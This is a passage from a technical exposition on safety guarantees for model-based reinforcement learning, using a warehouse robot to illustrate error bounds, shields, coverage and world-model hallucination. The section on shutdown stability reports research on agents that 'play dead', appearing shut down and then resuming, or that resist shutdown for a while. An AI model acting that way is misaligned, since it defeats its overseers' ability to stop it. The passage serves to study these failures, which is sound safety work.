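To certify a risk of one in a million per 1,000-second run, the warehouse's owners would need 3 million clean runs, which would take one robot 95 years or a fleet of 1,000 five weeks. That is far fewer than the 8 × 10¹⁸ trials that the additive bound required. Direct testing needs fewer trials because it counts one kind of event under one policy, so the number grows in proportion to 1/p instead of the square of the accuracy. But the result holds only for the tested policy, and the owners have to start again if they optimize it further. They can't use simulated runs instead, because 3 million clean runs in the model show only that p̂ is at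 most about one in a million, and at δ = 0.001 the real probability could still be 0.63 higher.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to tests in which people try to get harmful output from an AI model. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 harmful prompts in the AdvBench benchmark, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is about 0.57%. Kaur also calculates how strongly such a result favors one harm rate over another. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower one. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result multiplies those odds by only 0.77. One harmful answer among the 520 would be stronger evidence, multiplying them by 1.54. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms and far too small for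 rare catastrophic ones.

All of this assumes independent trials. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share equipment and operators, and that the limits don't apply if conditions change after testing. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, in which an AI agent has failed every test of a dangerous task but will get many more attempts once it is deployed. In one example the task has four steps, and the agent has failed ten out of ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record gives 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task within 169 single-step attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

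Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove their result for agents whose chance of success stays below the tested rate whatever has happened before. A low average chance isn't enough. Suppose a pod falls only if two safeguards both fail, and each fails one time in a thousand. If they fail independently, the pod falls one time in a million. If both fail exactly when the warehouse is very cold, it falls one time in a thousand.

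### A shield with an error budget

A world model can also help to prevent harm while the robot is running. A **shield** is a program that checks each action a policy proposes and replaces any that are too dangerous. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that relies on a backup policy trained only to avoid harm. For each proposed action, the shield estimates the probability that the robot ever reaches an unsafe state if it takes this action and follows the backup policy from then on. The shield allows the action only if this probability is below a risk budget for that step. If the budgets for all steps add up to at most ε, and the backup policy is safe enough from the starting states, the probability of harm over the whole run is at most ε, no matter what actions the other policy proposes.

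If the transition probabilities come from data, the shield's estimates can be wrong. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that any action that is too risky in the long run is already too risky within some number of steps, H*. For example, a car that is too close to an obstacle to brake in time soon hits it. They prove that the shield still works if the model's TV error is at most ε′/H* in every state and action, where ε′ is no larger than the step's budget. A longer horizon therefore requires a smaller error. This fits the harm-event bound, since an error of ε′/H* per step can change the probability of an event by at most ε′ over H* steps.

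Even a modest safety goal requires a very accurate model and a lot of data. Suppose the owners accept a 1% risk per 1,000-step run and divide it evenly, allowing a risk of 0.00001 per step. If a pod that is going to fall does so within 10 seconds, H* is 10, and the model's error can be at most one in a million. Goodall and Belardinelli show that the number of times each action must be tried in each state grows with (H*/ε′)², here a trillion, multiplied by the number of states and a logarithmic term. They consider an even split overly conservative and describe a less conservative method that subtracts only each action's immediate risk from the remaining risk budget.

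In tests on small simulated worlds, such as grids and a version of Pac-Man, RECREG met its safety target in almost all cases and fell short mainly in the larger worlds. In a comparison with another shield, ProbShield, the targets allowed risks of 1% to 5%. These experiments support the method for risks of that size, but a target of one in a million would be much harder to meet.

### Shutdown under small changes

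Sometimes the harm is that something fails to happen, as when an AI agent never shuts down. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that shuts down in one decision process will also do so in a slightly different one. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave.

Gunter and colleagues prove that shutdown is stable for nearly optimal agents, provided that no other state closely resembles a safe one. If every policy within ε of the best possible value reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, then in any sufficiently similar process, every policy within ε/2 of the best value takes at most N+1 steps on average. They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric, which treats two states as close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close.

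Without this condition, arbitrarily small changes can make a safe agent unsafe. Gunter and colleagues show this with an example they call "playing dead". They add a state almost identical to shutdown, except that the agent can take an action with a tiny chance of escaping. Every transition that used to lead to shutdown now leads to this state. The smaller the chance of escape, the closer the new process is to the old one, but nearly optimal policies in the new process never reach a safe state. With an escape chance of 0.001 per second, the agent would stay inactive for about 17 minutes on average and then resume acting.

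The harm-event bound helps explain why such a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose a model treats an off switch as permanent, but the real switch fails with probability 0.001 per second, so the model's TV error is only 0.001. The switch has a 1% chance of failing within 10 seconds and a 63% chance within 1,000 seconds. It is certain to fail eventually, because 1 − (1−δ)^T approaches 1 as T grows for any δ above zero. A small enough error can guarantee that an agent will probably stay off for an hour, but not that it will stay off forever.

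Gunter and colleagues also study fixed policies, such as a trained language model. In this case a small change to the process can't cause a sudden drop in the probability of eventually shutting down. For small enough changes, the drop is less than the size of the change times

m(1+m) · (number of safe states), with m = 1/(1−λ)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown, and m is roughly the number of steps it takes to get there. The size of the change includes the sum of the changes in all transition probabilities. With one safe state and m = 1,000, keeping the drop below 1% requires a total change of at most about 10⁻⁸. The bound on the drop grows with the square of a time horizon, as the bound in the linear simulation lemma does.

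Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems permit may be too small to be useful in practice, and that an agent might resist shutdown for a while before giving in. They also point out that adding a one-in-N chance of shutdown to every step makes a process "safe" by their definition. If N is large, this change is tiny and does nothing to stop the agent from causing harm before it shuts down.

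### Low stakes and high stakes

For many kinds of mistake, a guarantee about rare events isn't necessary. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), calls a situation **low-stakes** if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In that case, he writes in *low stakes alignment*, only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If the warehouse model is wrong about which aisle is faster, the robot loses a few seconds on each trip until the owners retrain the model. But an error about a dangerous manoeuvre could kill someone before they have a chance to retrain it.

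In Christiano's formal version, a system makes T decisions, each of which can change the total utility by at most ρ, and it can learn from a decision only after a delay of k steps. The goal is a total utility within a constant multiple of ρk√T of what an aligned system would achieve. This allows an average shortfall per decision proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. With a million decisions and a delay of 10 steps, the average is about 0.01ρ, leaving out the constant. That is a negligible one cent if ρ is $1, but $500,000 if ρ is $50 million.

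In a low-stakes setting, a small average error on recent data can be enough, because the mistakes that matter keep appearing in the data. Christiano says that the √T guarantee is proven only for convex problems, a mathematically simple class that excludes neural networks, but he expects something similar to hold for neural networks. He also thinks that AI could still do harm in a low-stakes setting, because a situation could deteriorate in thousands of small steps that people don't understand. He splits alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes, and says that he doesn't quite know how to formulate the second.

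Cohen and colleagues study an agent that imitates a human demonstrator in an environment that never resets, where a single mistake can matter a great deal because the agent can't undo it. The agent acts in the same world as the demonstrator and only has to predict what the demonstrator would do, so it doesn't need a world model. It considers a set of the most plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Because the models disagree, these probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the demonstrator to choose. The agent therefore takes an action on its own only if every model in the set assigns that action a nonzero probability.

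Cohen and colleagues prove that any event sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator. They also bound the KL divergence KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator), so the imitator can't cause events that the demonstrator never would. For much the same reason, other methods limit how far an optimized policy may depart from a trusted one.

The guarantee for rare events is extremely weak, because the limit on an event's probability under the imitator shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of its probability under the demonstrator. A very easy case has two possible actions, 1,000 steps, and an agent that initially gives the true model of the demonstrator a probability of one half. If the threshold for taking a model seriously is 0.05, the formula limits an event to 1% under the imitator only if its probability under the demonstrator is below about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even then,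 the limit doesn't apply if the agent at some point stops considering the true model, which has a probability of up to 10%.

The agent does much better than this in a toy example where it recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if it gets their recommendations wrong. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with losing a client in up to 14% of runs.

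The proof also requires the true demonstrator to be one of the models the agent considers from the start, and Bayesian bounds on harm usually need a similar assumption about the world. Cohen and colleagues say that including the true demonstrator is infeasible in many contexts. They find it plausible that if the closest available model of the demonstrator rarely causes a bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but they have not proved this.

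## Error on the training data and error where the policy goes

The bounds in the last two sections depend on δ, the model's largest one-step error, which developers rarely know. Developers can test the model on recorded transitions held back from training, but this measures only its average error over the situations in the log. In the ramp example, that average was 0 although δ was 1.

An average error can still support a guarantee if it covers the situations the policy will encounter. The guarantee weakens as the policy moves further from the data.

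### What a test on held-out data measures

Developers can't calculate even the average TV error from a log, because TV compares whole distributions and the log contains only one next state for most states and actions. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also state their guarantees in terms of KL divergence, which training can reduce using samples alone. If the divergence KL(P‖P̂) between reality and the model averages K, the average TV error is at most √(K/2). Guaranteeing an average TV error of at most 0.001 this way requires K to be at most 0.000002.

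The KL divergence can't be observed directly either. The usual test score is the log loss, which averages −ln of the probability that the model gave to whatever happened next. Dann and colleagues split this score into the KL divergence and a part that comes from the randomness of the environment. At the corner from the first section, where the model halves the chance of toppling, a perfect model would have a log loss of 0.2034, and this model has 0.2036. Someone who sees the score of 0.2036 but doesn't know how random the real corner is can't tell whether the model is perfect.

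### The error along the policy's path

The proof of the simulation lemma began with an exact formula for the value gap and brought in δ only at the end. Stopping earlier gives a bound that uses an average instead. Summed over all time steps, the exact formula is

V̂(π) − V(π) = γ Σ d̂(s, a) · Σ (P̂(s′) − P(s′)) · V(s′)

Here d̂ is the policy's occupancy in the model. The outer sum runs over all states and actions, and the inner sum over all next states. The inner sum is at most the TV error at that state and action, multiplied by the range of possible values, 1/(1−γ). The occupancies also add up to 1/(1−γ). So

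|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ γ ε̂(π) / (1−γ)²

where ε̂(π) is the model's average TV error over the policy's discounted visits in the model. This is the linear bound with an average in place of δ, and errors in places that the policy never reaches drop out.

The proof also works with the model and reality swapped. The formula then weights each error by the policy's real occupancy d and uses the model's values V̂ for the next states. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses this version.

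For the fast policy on the ramp, the limit on the value gap depends heavily on which path the error is averaged over. The average error along the policy's real path is about 0.006, which limits the gap to about 60, exactly the gap that occurs. The average error along its path in the model is about 0.015, which gives a limit of about 152, although no gap can exceed 100. This limit is so high because the simulated robot takes the ramp repeatedly and the bound counts the full 100 for each descent. The exact formula counts only the real value of continuing from the bottom of the ramp, which is about 40 because the pod falls on the next descent.

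The two occupancies also become available at different times. Developers can compute the model's occupancy before the robot moves, by running the policy in the model. This shows where the model has to be accurate, but they still need real data from those places to check whether it is. The real occupancy becomes available only after deployment, when the robot records what happens wherever it goes. Those records provide the data for checking the model, but the pod may already have fallen by then.

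The same averaging works for harm events. In the previous section, we paired a simulated run with a real one so that they separate at each step with a probability equal to the model's error there. The probability that they separate within T steps is therefore at most the expected sum of the errors along either the simulated or the real path. Suppose the errors along a 1,000-step path average one in 100,000. The real probability of toppling a pod is then at most one percentage point above the model's prediction, even if the model is very inaccurate elsewhere.

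Prediction error counts all mistakes equally, even when it is averaged over the states the policy visits. Vemula and colleagues give an example in which a single choice decides whether the agent reaches a state with a penalty of 1 per step, when every other state has almost no penalty. A model that is wrong only about that choice has a lower prediction error than one that is right about it and wrong everywhere else, but it is worse for choosing actions.

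### From the data to the policy

To get from the error on the data to the error along the policy's path, let μ(s, a) be the share of the data that comes from each state and action, and let p(s, a) be the share of the policy's discounted visits. Suppose that p(s, a) is at most κ times μ(s, a) everywhere. Then each error counts at most κ times as much along the path as it does in the data, so

average error along the path ≤ κ · average error on the data

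The smallest such κ is the **concentrability coefficient**, the largest ratio between the two densities. The value gap is then at most γκε/(1−γ)², where ε is the average TV error on the data. Dann and colleagues use one κ for a whole class of policies, so the guarantee holds for every policy in the class.

Suppose the warehouse has a loading dock with a slicker floor, and 1 in 10,000 recorded transitions come from there. The model is perfect everywhere else but treats the dock like ordinary floor, and its TV error on the dock is 1. Its average error is then only 0.0001, a tenth of the 0.001 standard. A test on 10,000 random transitions from the log would have a 37% chance of including none from the dock.

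| Policy's share of time at the dock | κ | Average error along its path | Limit on the value gap, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, as in the data | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.001 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | 100 (no limit) |

The guarantee is worthless even if the policy spends only 1% of its time at the dock. At γ = 0.99, a single step at the start of the run accounts for that 1%, and one step is enough to topple a pod. A robot that works only at the dock spends its whole run where the model is completely wrong. To keep the average error along that robot's path below 0.001 with κ = 10,000, the average error on the data would have to be below one in ten million.

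If the policy does something that never occurs in the data, κ is infinite and the bound gives no limit. This happens with the fast policy, because the log contains no full-speed descent.

We can also define κ with the model's occupancy. Before deployment, developers can then run the policy in the model and compare where it goes with the log. The fast policy would fail this check. Methods that penalize a policy for leaving the data use the same idea. In a toy warehouse with 1,000 states, developers can do the check by counting. Camera images are hardly ever identical, so developers have to decide which situations are similar enough to count as the same. If they put the dock and the ordinary floor in one category, the check will miss the problem.

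Luo and colleagues give a version of the bound without a density ratio. It adds a term for how much the new policy's actions differ from those of the policy that collected the data, measured by the largest KL divergence in any state. For the warehouse robot, this term alone exceeds 10 unless the divergence is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. At that divergence, the new policy could act differently in only about one step in 4,000, which leaves almost no room to optimize.

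Dann and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem. A good guarantee needs data from the places the optimized policy will visit, but nobody knows which places those are until there is a model to optimize the policy in.

### Fitting once, or fitting again after each plan

Ross and Bagnell propose a solution for the "agnostic" case, in which no model that the developers could fit is exactly right. Control engineers usually assume that some available model is right and that they can identify it with enough varied data.

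Ross and Bagnell first analyse the simplest procedure, which they call Batch. It samples transitions from a fixed distribution of states and actions, fits a model to them, and finds a good policy in the model. For rewards between 0 and 1, and with TV as the measure of error, their bound is

V(π′) − V(π̂) ≤ ε_plan + (κ(π̂) + κ(π′)) · γε / (1−γ)²

Here π̂ is the chosen policy and π′ is any policy we compare it with. The planning error ε_plan is how far π̂ falls short of π′ in the model. Ross and Bagnell prove that the bound is tight, meaning that the loss equals it in some environments.

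The coefficient κ(π′) is unavoidable, because no method can compete with policies that visit regions the training data doesn't cover. Ross and Bagnell see κ(π̂) as the major drawback, since it is unknown in advance and they expect it to be large in practice. If the model underestimates the cost of a rarely sampled region, the optimizer will favour policies that go there.

The ramp example shows that fitting a model once on fixed data can fail, because the optimizer picked a policy worth only half as much as the operators' cautious one. If the ramp came at the start of the run, the fast policy would earn only 1. Another thousand hours of slow driving wouldn't correct the model, because its average error on the data is already 0.

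When developers can't predict where the policy will go, the best choice for Batch is often to sample every state-action pair equally. In the toy warehouse with 1,000 states and five actions, κ is then at most 5,000 for every policy. But guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.001 along the path would require an average error of at most 0.0000002 on the data.

The repair is to collect new data after every plan. Ross and Bagnell adapted it from DAgger, an earlier algorithm for imitating an expert. In each round, the developers

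1. find a good policy in the current model,
2. collect half of the round's new data by running that policy in reality, and the other half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's demonstrations,
3. add the new data to everything collected so far, and fit the model again.

At the end, they keep the best policy from all the rounds. Its guarantee is

V(π′) − V(π̂) ≤ ε_plan + 2κ(π′) · γε / (1−γ)²

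where ε_plan and ε are now averages over the rounds, and ε compares each model with the data that its own policy helped to collect. The coefficient κ(π̂) has disappeared. Half of each round's data comes from the policy itself, so the error along its path is at most twice the error on that data. Given a suitable learning method and enough rounds, ε approaches the lowest error that any single available model could achieve on the combined data. Ross and Bagnell conclude that the procedure either finds good policies or reveals that no available model fits the data well, in which case the developers need a better kind of model. Batch can fail without any such warning.

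Ross and Bagnell tested both procedures on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The helicopter had to hover or circle a point with its nose facing inwards. They tried three exploration distributions: small random variations around the desired path, an expert controller, and the same expert with added noise. DAgger outperformed Batch with all three and eventually did well with each. In the hovering task, Batch did well with only one. An earlier method, which used the expert's data only in the first round, improved at first and then stalled. Ross and Bagnell therefore consider the even split important, because the model could otherwise fit the expert's data poorly as the amount of other data grew.

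The guarantee also depends on the planner. *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* shows that DAgger may perform poorly when the planner is far from optimal, which is usually the case for complex problems.

The larger problem for limiting harm is that the repair requires running flawed policies in reality. A crash in a helicopter simulator does no real damage, but the warehouse's owners would learn about the ramp by losing a pod. If only one descent in 10,000 toppled the pod, it would take about 10,000 real descents on average for the accident to appear in the data. The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, or one chosen from it at random, but not every policy the owners try along the way.

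### Coverage in a large video model

We can't tell from the theory how closely a neural network's errors follow gaps in its data, since a network may generalize well to situations it has never seen. Hansen and Wang (2026) studied this in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, using 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. Every frame comes with the action taken and the reward. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

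The model works in three stages. An encoder compresses each image into a code, a dynamics network predicts the next code from the current ones and the action, and a decoder turns codes back into images. Hansen and Wang use "hallucination" for output that looks plausible but doesn't match reality, and they distinguish three kinds:

- In *perceptual* hallucination, the encoder and decoder already get the current scene wrong. Given an unfamiliar maze, for example, the model may draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
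- In *action-marginalized* hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action, so the model behaves like a video generator that nobody can steer.
- In *scene-diverging* hallucination, something impossible happens during a longer prediction. In the game Pong, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang then looked for warning signals that can be computed without knowing the real outcome. For the first, they decoded a predicted code into an image, encoded it again and measured how much the code had changed. For the second, they measured how much the prediction shifted as the network refined it from random noise. For the third, they repeated the prediction with different noise and measured how much the results disagreed. They divided all three by the amount of motion in the scene, because motion raises the signals even when the model is right.

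On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, the rank correlation between each signal and the error of the predicted video had an absolute value of about 0.80. Hansen and Wang also measured how well the signals separate failures from successes. The scores below give the probability that a random failure ranks above a random success, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Predictor | Model ignores the action | Scene diverges |
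|---|---|---|
| Change after decoding and encoding | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Instability during refinement | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Disagreement between noise samples | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The signals clearly work, but for diverging scenes they are hardly better than the amount of motion alone. The last row suggests that the amount of data on a task matters little. Errors seem to depend instead on which situations within the task the data include. In the four tasks that Hansen and Wang mapped, errors concentrated at the edges of the area the data covered.

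The strongest evidence for the role of coverage comes from the ten held-back tasks. Before the model was trained on these tasks, its predicted videos were worse than repeating the last frame. Hansen and Wang then trained it further on 50 recorded runs per task, varying only how they had collected the runs. They measured how well a planner performed with each version of the model.

| Extra training data | Planner's score, from 0 to 1 |
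|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Runs in which the agent does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Runs chosen to raise one of the warning signals | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | 0.390 |

A policy that picks random actions without any model scores 0.118. The idle runs greatly improved the model's predictions on a test set of expert and human play, yet the planner did worse than before. A likely reason is that the planner considers many actions that an idle agent never takes. The scores are noisy, with only three trials per task, but they suggest that lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better plans, even when it is measured on good test data.

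Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. Their results support this for common errors in simulated tasks but don't show whether it holds for much larger models or for real robots. Rare accidents are a harder case. All three signals respond to instability or inconsistency in the model's own output, so a model that has consistently learned the wrong floor for the loading dock could pass every check.

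### What a Bayesian agent learns from its own path

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of many possible worlds instead of relying on a single fitted model. It averages their predictions, weighted by those probabilities, and updates the probabilities as it acts. The agent has a guarantee, but it also applies only to the path the agent takes.

The guarantee comes from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* describes it using two observers who start with different beliefs and watch the same stream of data forever. If everything the first observer considers possible also has a positive probability according to the second, then, with probability 1 according to the first, their predictions converge in total variation. If reality takes the place of the first observer, a Bayesian's predictions converge to the truth.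 It is enough that the Bayesian's initial beliefs give the true world a positive probability.

This convergence covers the entire infinite future. With a fixed error of 0.001 per step, the probability of harm could eventually be anything, but here the bound on the gap shrinks to zero however long the future is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the agent even learns the truth of claims that no finite record could prove, such as "all ravens are black".

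The theorem doesn't give a time by which the error must be small, but a related bound in the same work limits the total error. If the agent initially assigns probability w to the true world, the expected KL divergences of all its one-step predictions add up to at most ln(1/w). With w = 0.001, that is about 6.9. A TV error above 0.001 implies a KL divergence above two in a million, so the expected number of steps with an error that large is at most about 3.5 million. At one step per second, that is about 40 days, and those steps needn't come at the beginning.

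Here the data depend on the agent's actions, so the theorem covers only futures in which the agent keeps following its policy. Leike and Hutter (2015) discuss this limit in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI gives every computable environment a positive probability and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It learns to predict correctly the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take.

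Leike and Hutter show how badly this can go with their **dogmatic prior**. They start with any computable policy π and any ordinary set of initial beliefs over all computable environments. Then they add one more possible world, which behaves exactly as the ordinary beliefs predict as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, it goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. The dogmatic prior gives this world a probability of 1/(1+ε), or about 99% when ε = 0.01, and leaves the rest to the ordinary beliefs.

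While the agent follows π, the hell world and the ordinary beliefs make identical predictions, so no observation can change the 99% probability it assigns to the hell world. If we scale values so that the maximum is 1, a deviation is worth at most ε/(1+ε), or about 0.0099, because it can bring reward only if the hell world isn't real. The agent therefore sticks to π as long as π's expected value is above ε. Leike and Hutter prove this for every computable π, so a suitable prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy, including a very bad one.

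For example, let π be a route on which the warehouse robot topples a pod with probability 0.001 per second. At γ = 0.99, this route earns 91% of the maximum value. If the ordinary beliefs describe the route correctly, an agent with the dogmatic prior estimates the risk of toppling accurately and has zero error along its own path. It still takes the risk every second, because it believes every safer route has a 99% chance of leading to hell.

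Leike and Hutter mention that extra exploration, or optimism about unfamiliar actions, can lessen the problem. Both lead the agent to try actions it would otherwise avoid. In the warehouse, one of those actions is driving down the ramp at full speed. An agent that wrongly expects this to be safe will correct its mistake only after the pod has fallen.

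## How errors grow over long horizons, and when feedback corrects them

The bounds in the previous sections assume the worst possible outcome as soon as the simulated and real runs differ at all. That assumption is reasonable when a pod has toppled, but far too pessimistic when a robot is a millimetre off its line.

### Separation and distance

As a run gets longer, the probability that the predicted and real runs have separated adds up from step to step, but it can't exceed 1. The distance between the predicted and real positions has no such limit, and it grows exponentially if the dynamics amplify small differences. A 1 mm difference that grows by 5% every second reaches 13 cm after 100 seconds and 17 m after 200.

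The same object can either damp a disturbance or amplify it. A pod that gets a small knock rocks back to upright, and the knock soon makes no difference. Once the pod leans past its balance point, every extra degree makes it fall faster.

Total variation (TV) distance ignores physical distance. Suppose the robot moves exactly 1 m every second and the model predicts 1.001 m. Both are deterministic, so each gives probability 1 to a single position. Because the two positions differ, the TV is 1, the maximum, and the tight bound on the value gap is 99 out of 100. Yet the error is harmless if the robot checks its position against floor markers every second, because the prediction for the next second is then never off by more than a millimetre.

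A more accurate model wouldn't help, because an error of a thousandth of a millimetre also gives a TV of 1. Randomness in the real motion reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the robot's real position varies with a standard deviation of 1 cm, an offset of 1 mm gives a TV of about 0.04. A TV of 0.001 would require an offset of about 0.025 mm.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the same difficulty affects programs that learn to copy an expert's actions. From n exact examples, a learner can estimate a smooth function to within about 1/n, but its estimate will almost never be exactly right. Guarantees that count every inexact action as a full mistake therefore don't apply to steering angles or motor forces, however accurate the estimates are.

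### Wasserstein distance and the growth factor

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure model error by the **Wasserstein distance**, the smallest average distance we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For the robot that moves 1 m instead of 1.001 m, this distance is 1 mm.

The second ingredient is a growth factor K, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. If two copies of the robot start a distance x apart and take the same action, they are at most Kx apart after one step. Suppose the model's one-step Wasserstein error is at most Δ for every state and action. After each step, the distance between prediction and reality is then at most K times the previous distance, plus a new error of Δ. Over n steps with a fixed sequence of actions, this adds up to

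distance after n steps ≤ Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

Asadi and colleagues prove that K can be the growth factor of the model or of reality, whichever is smaller. They also give an example where each step multiplies the position by K and the model adds Δ, so the error reaches the limit exactly. The table shows the limit for Δ = 1 mm.

| Growth factor K | 10 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
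| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.05 | 13 mm | 2.6 m | 346 m |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 138 m | 1,900 km |

After ten steps the growth factor hardly matters. After 200, it decides whether the same model is accurate to a centimetre or useless.

The bound also carries over to value if nearby states have similar rewards. Let L be the most that the reward can change per metre. For a simplified problem with a single action, the value gap is at most

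γLΔ / ((1−γ)(1−γK))

Luo and colleagues require K to be below 1/γ, so that discounting outpaces the growth. With γ = 0.99, Δ = 1 mm and a reward that changes by at most 1 per metre, the limit is 0.9 for K = 0.9, 9.9 for K = 1 and 19.6 for K = 1.005. Above K = 1.0101, the formula gives no limit.

In experiments with 100,000 small random processes, Asadi and colleagues found that Wasserstein error tracked the error in value better than TV or KL when similar states had similar rewards. It had no advantage when rewards were random. They also trained neural networks with a cap on the growth factor to balance a pole and swing up a pendulum. An intermediate cap led to the best policies. A loose cap lets errors compound, while a tight one stops the network from representing motion that actually amplifies differences.

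Wasserstein distance has its own weakness for harm events, because it is an average and a small average can include rare, large errors. A model with an error of 1 mm may always be off by 1 mm, or it may be exactly right 99.9% of the time and a metre off the other 0.1%. How much a safety margin helps depends on which is true. Suppose the robot's predicted path always stays 10 cm away from any position where the pod could topple. If the dynamics are deterministic and the real path is never more than 1 cm from the predicted one, the pod can't topple. If 1 cm is only the average distance between them at a given moment, the chance that the robot is at least 10 cm off at that moment could be as high as 10%.

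The growth factor K must also hold everywhere, including at edges. Two robots that start a millimetre apart can end up in very different places if one robot's wheel stays on the ramp and the other's drops off. No moderate K is large enough for that step, so the bound is useful only for policies that keep away from such edges.

### A model fed with its own output

A growth factor describes how small differences grow or shrink, but a learned model can also fail because its own predictions lead it to states unlike those in its training data. Developers usually train a model to predict the next state from a real one. In a long simulation, every prediction after the first starts from a state the model produced. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) uses a simple video game to show how much this matters.

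The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, and a hit adds 10, or 20 if it strikes the column with the target's bullseye. The bullseyes move back and forth, so predicting them requires two successive images, but the model receives only one. It can therefore predict everything except the bullseyes. This flaw seems minor, since a player can score well without the bullseyes.

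In a simulated run, however, the model draws a bullseye in the wrong place, producing an image that never occurs in the real game and that the model was not trained to handle. Each prediction after that has more errors than the last, and within a few steps the targets disappear. A planner that uses this model therefore predicts no benefit from shooting, even though the model has the lowest one-step error that any model of its kind can achieve.

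Talvitie compares it with another model that makes the same errors on real images but produces sensible images when given faulty ones. Only the second is useful for planning, even though both are equally accurate on real data. To get such a model, developers can run the model and the game side by side and train the model to predict the game's next image from the model's own faulty image. Talvitie had introduced this method earlier and called it Hallucinated Replay.

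Talvitie proves that the error measured this way gives a tighter bound on the value gap than ordinary one-step error, but only for deterministic environments and policies that choose actions without looking at the state. In a random environment, the method can penalize a perfect model. If a coin lands heads in reality but tails in the simulation, and then stays as it fell, the model is right to keep predicting tails, and training it to predict heads would make it worse.

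Luo and colleagues describe two alternatives. The first is to have the model predict several steps at once from a real state and a list of actions. This avoids feeding the model its own predictions, but the function is harder to learn. The second is to train the model until another network can't distinguish the transitions in its full runs from real ones. The model's part of the error bound then grows in proportion to the horizon rather than the horizon squared, but reaching a given error by this measure takes more data.

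### Short rollouts from real states

Developers can also avoid long simulations. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced a method called model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which uses a model for only a few steps at a time. They begin with a bound for full-length simulations. For rewards between 0 and 1,

V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − 2γ(ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1−γ)² − 4ε_π / (1−γ)

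Here ε_m is the model's average TV error on states visited by the policy that collected the data, at the time step where that average is largest, and ε_π is the largest TV distance between the old and new policies' action distributions in any state. For the warehouse robot, a model error of 0.001 alone lowers the guarantee by 19.8 out of 100. The guarantee becomes worthless once ε_π exceeds about 0.002, so it is useful only if the new policy acts differently in at most about one step in 500.

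In a **branched rollout**, the simulation starts from a state that the real robot has visited and runs the new policy in the model for k steps. The bound then has a part that shrinks with k and a part that grows. If ε′ is the model's error under the new policy, the most that the real value can fall short simplifies to

2 · [γ^k · ε_π / (1−γ)² + k · ε′ / (1−γ)]

The first part arises because the simulations start from states the old policy reached. It shrinks as the simulation gets longer and includes more of the new policy's own behaviour. The second part is the accumulated model error. Another simulated step lowers the total only if γ^k · ε_π is greater than ε′. With ε_π = 0.002 and ε′ = 0.001, the best length is 69 steps. If the model's error is as large as the change in policy, the best length is zero.

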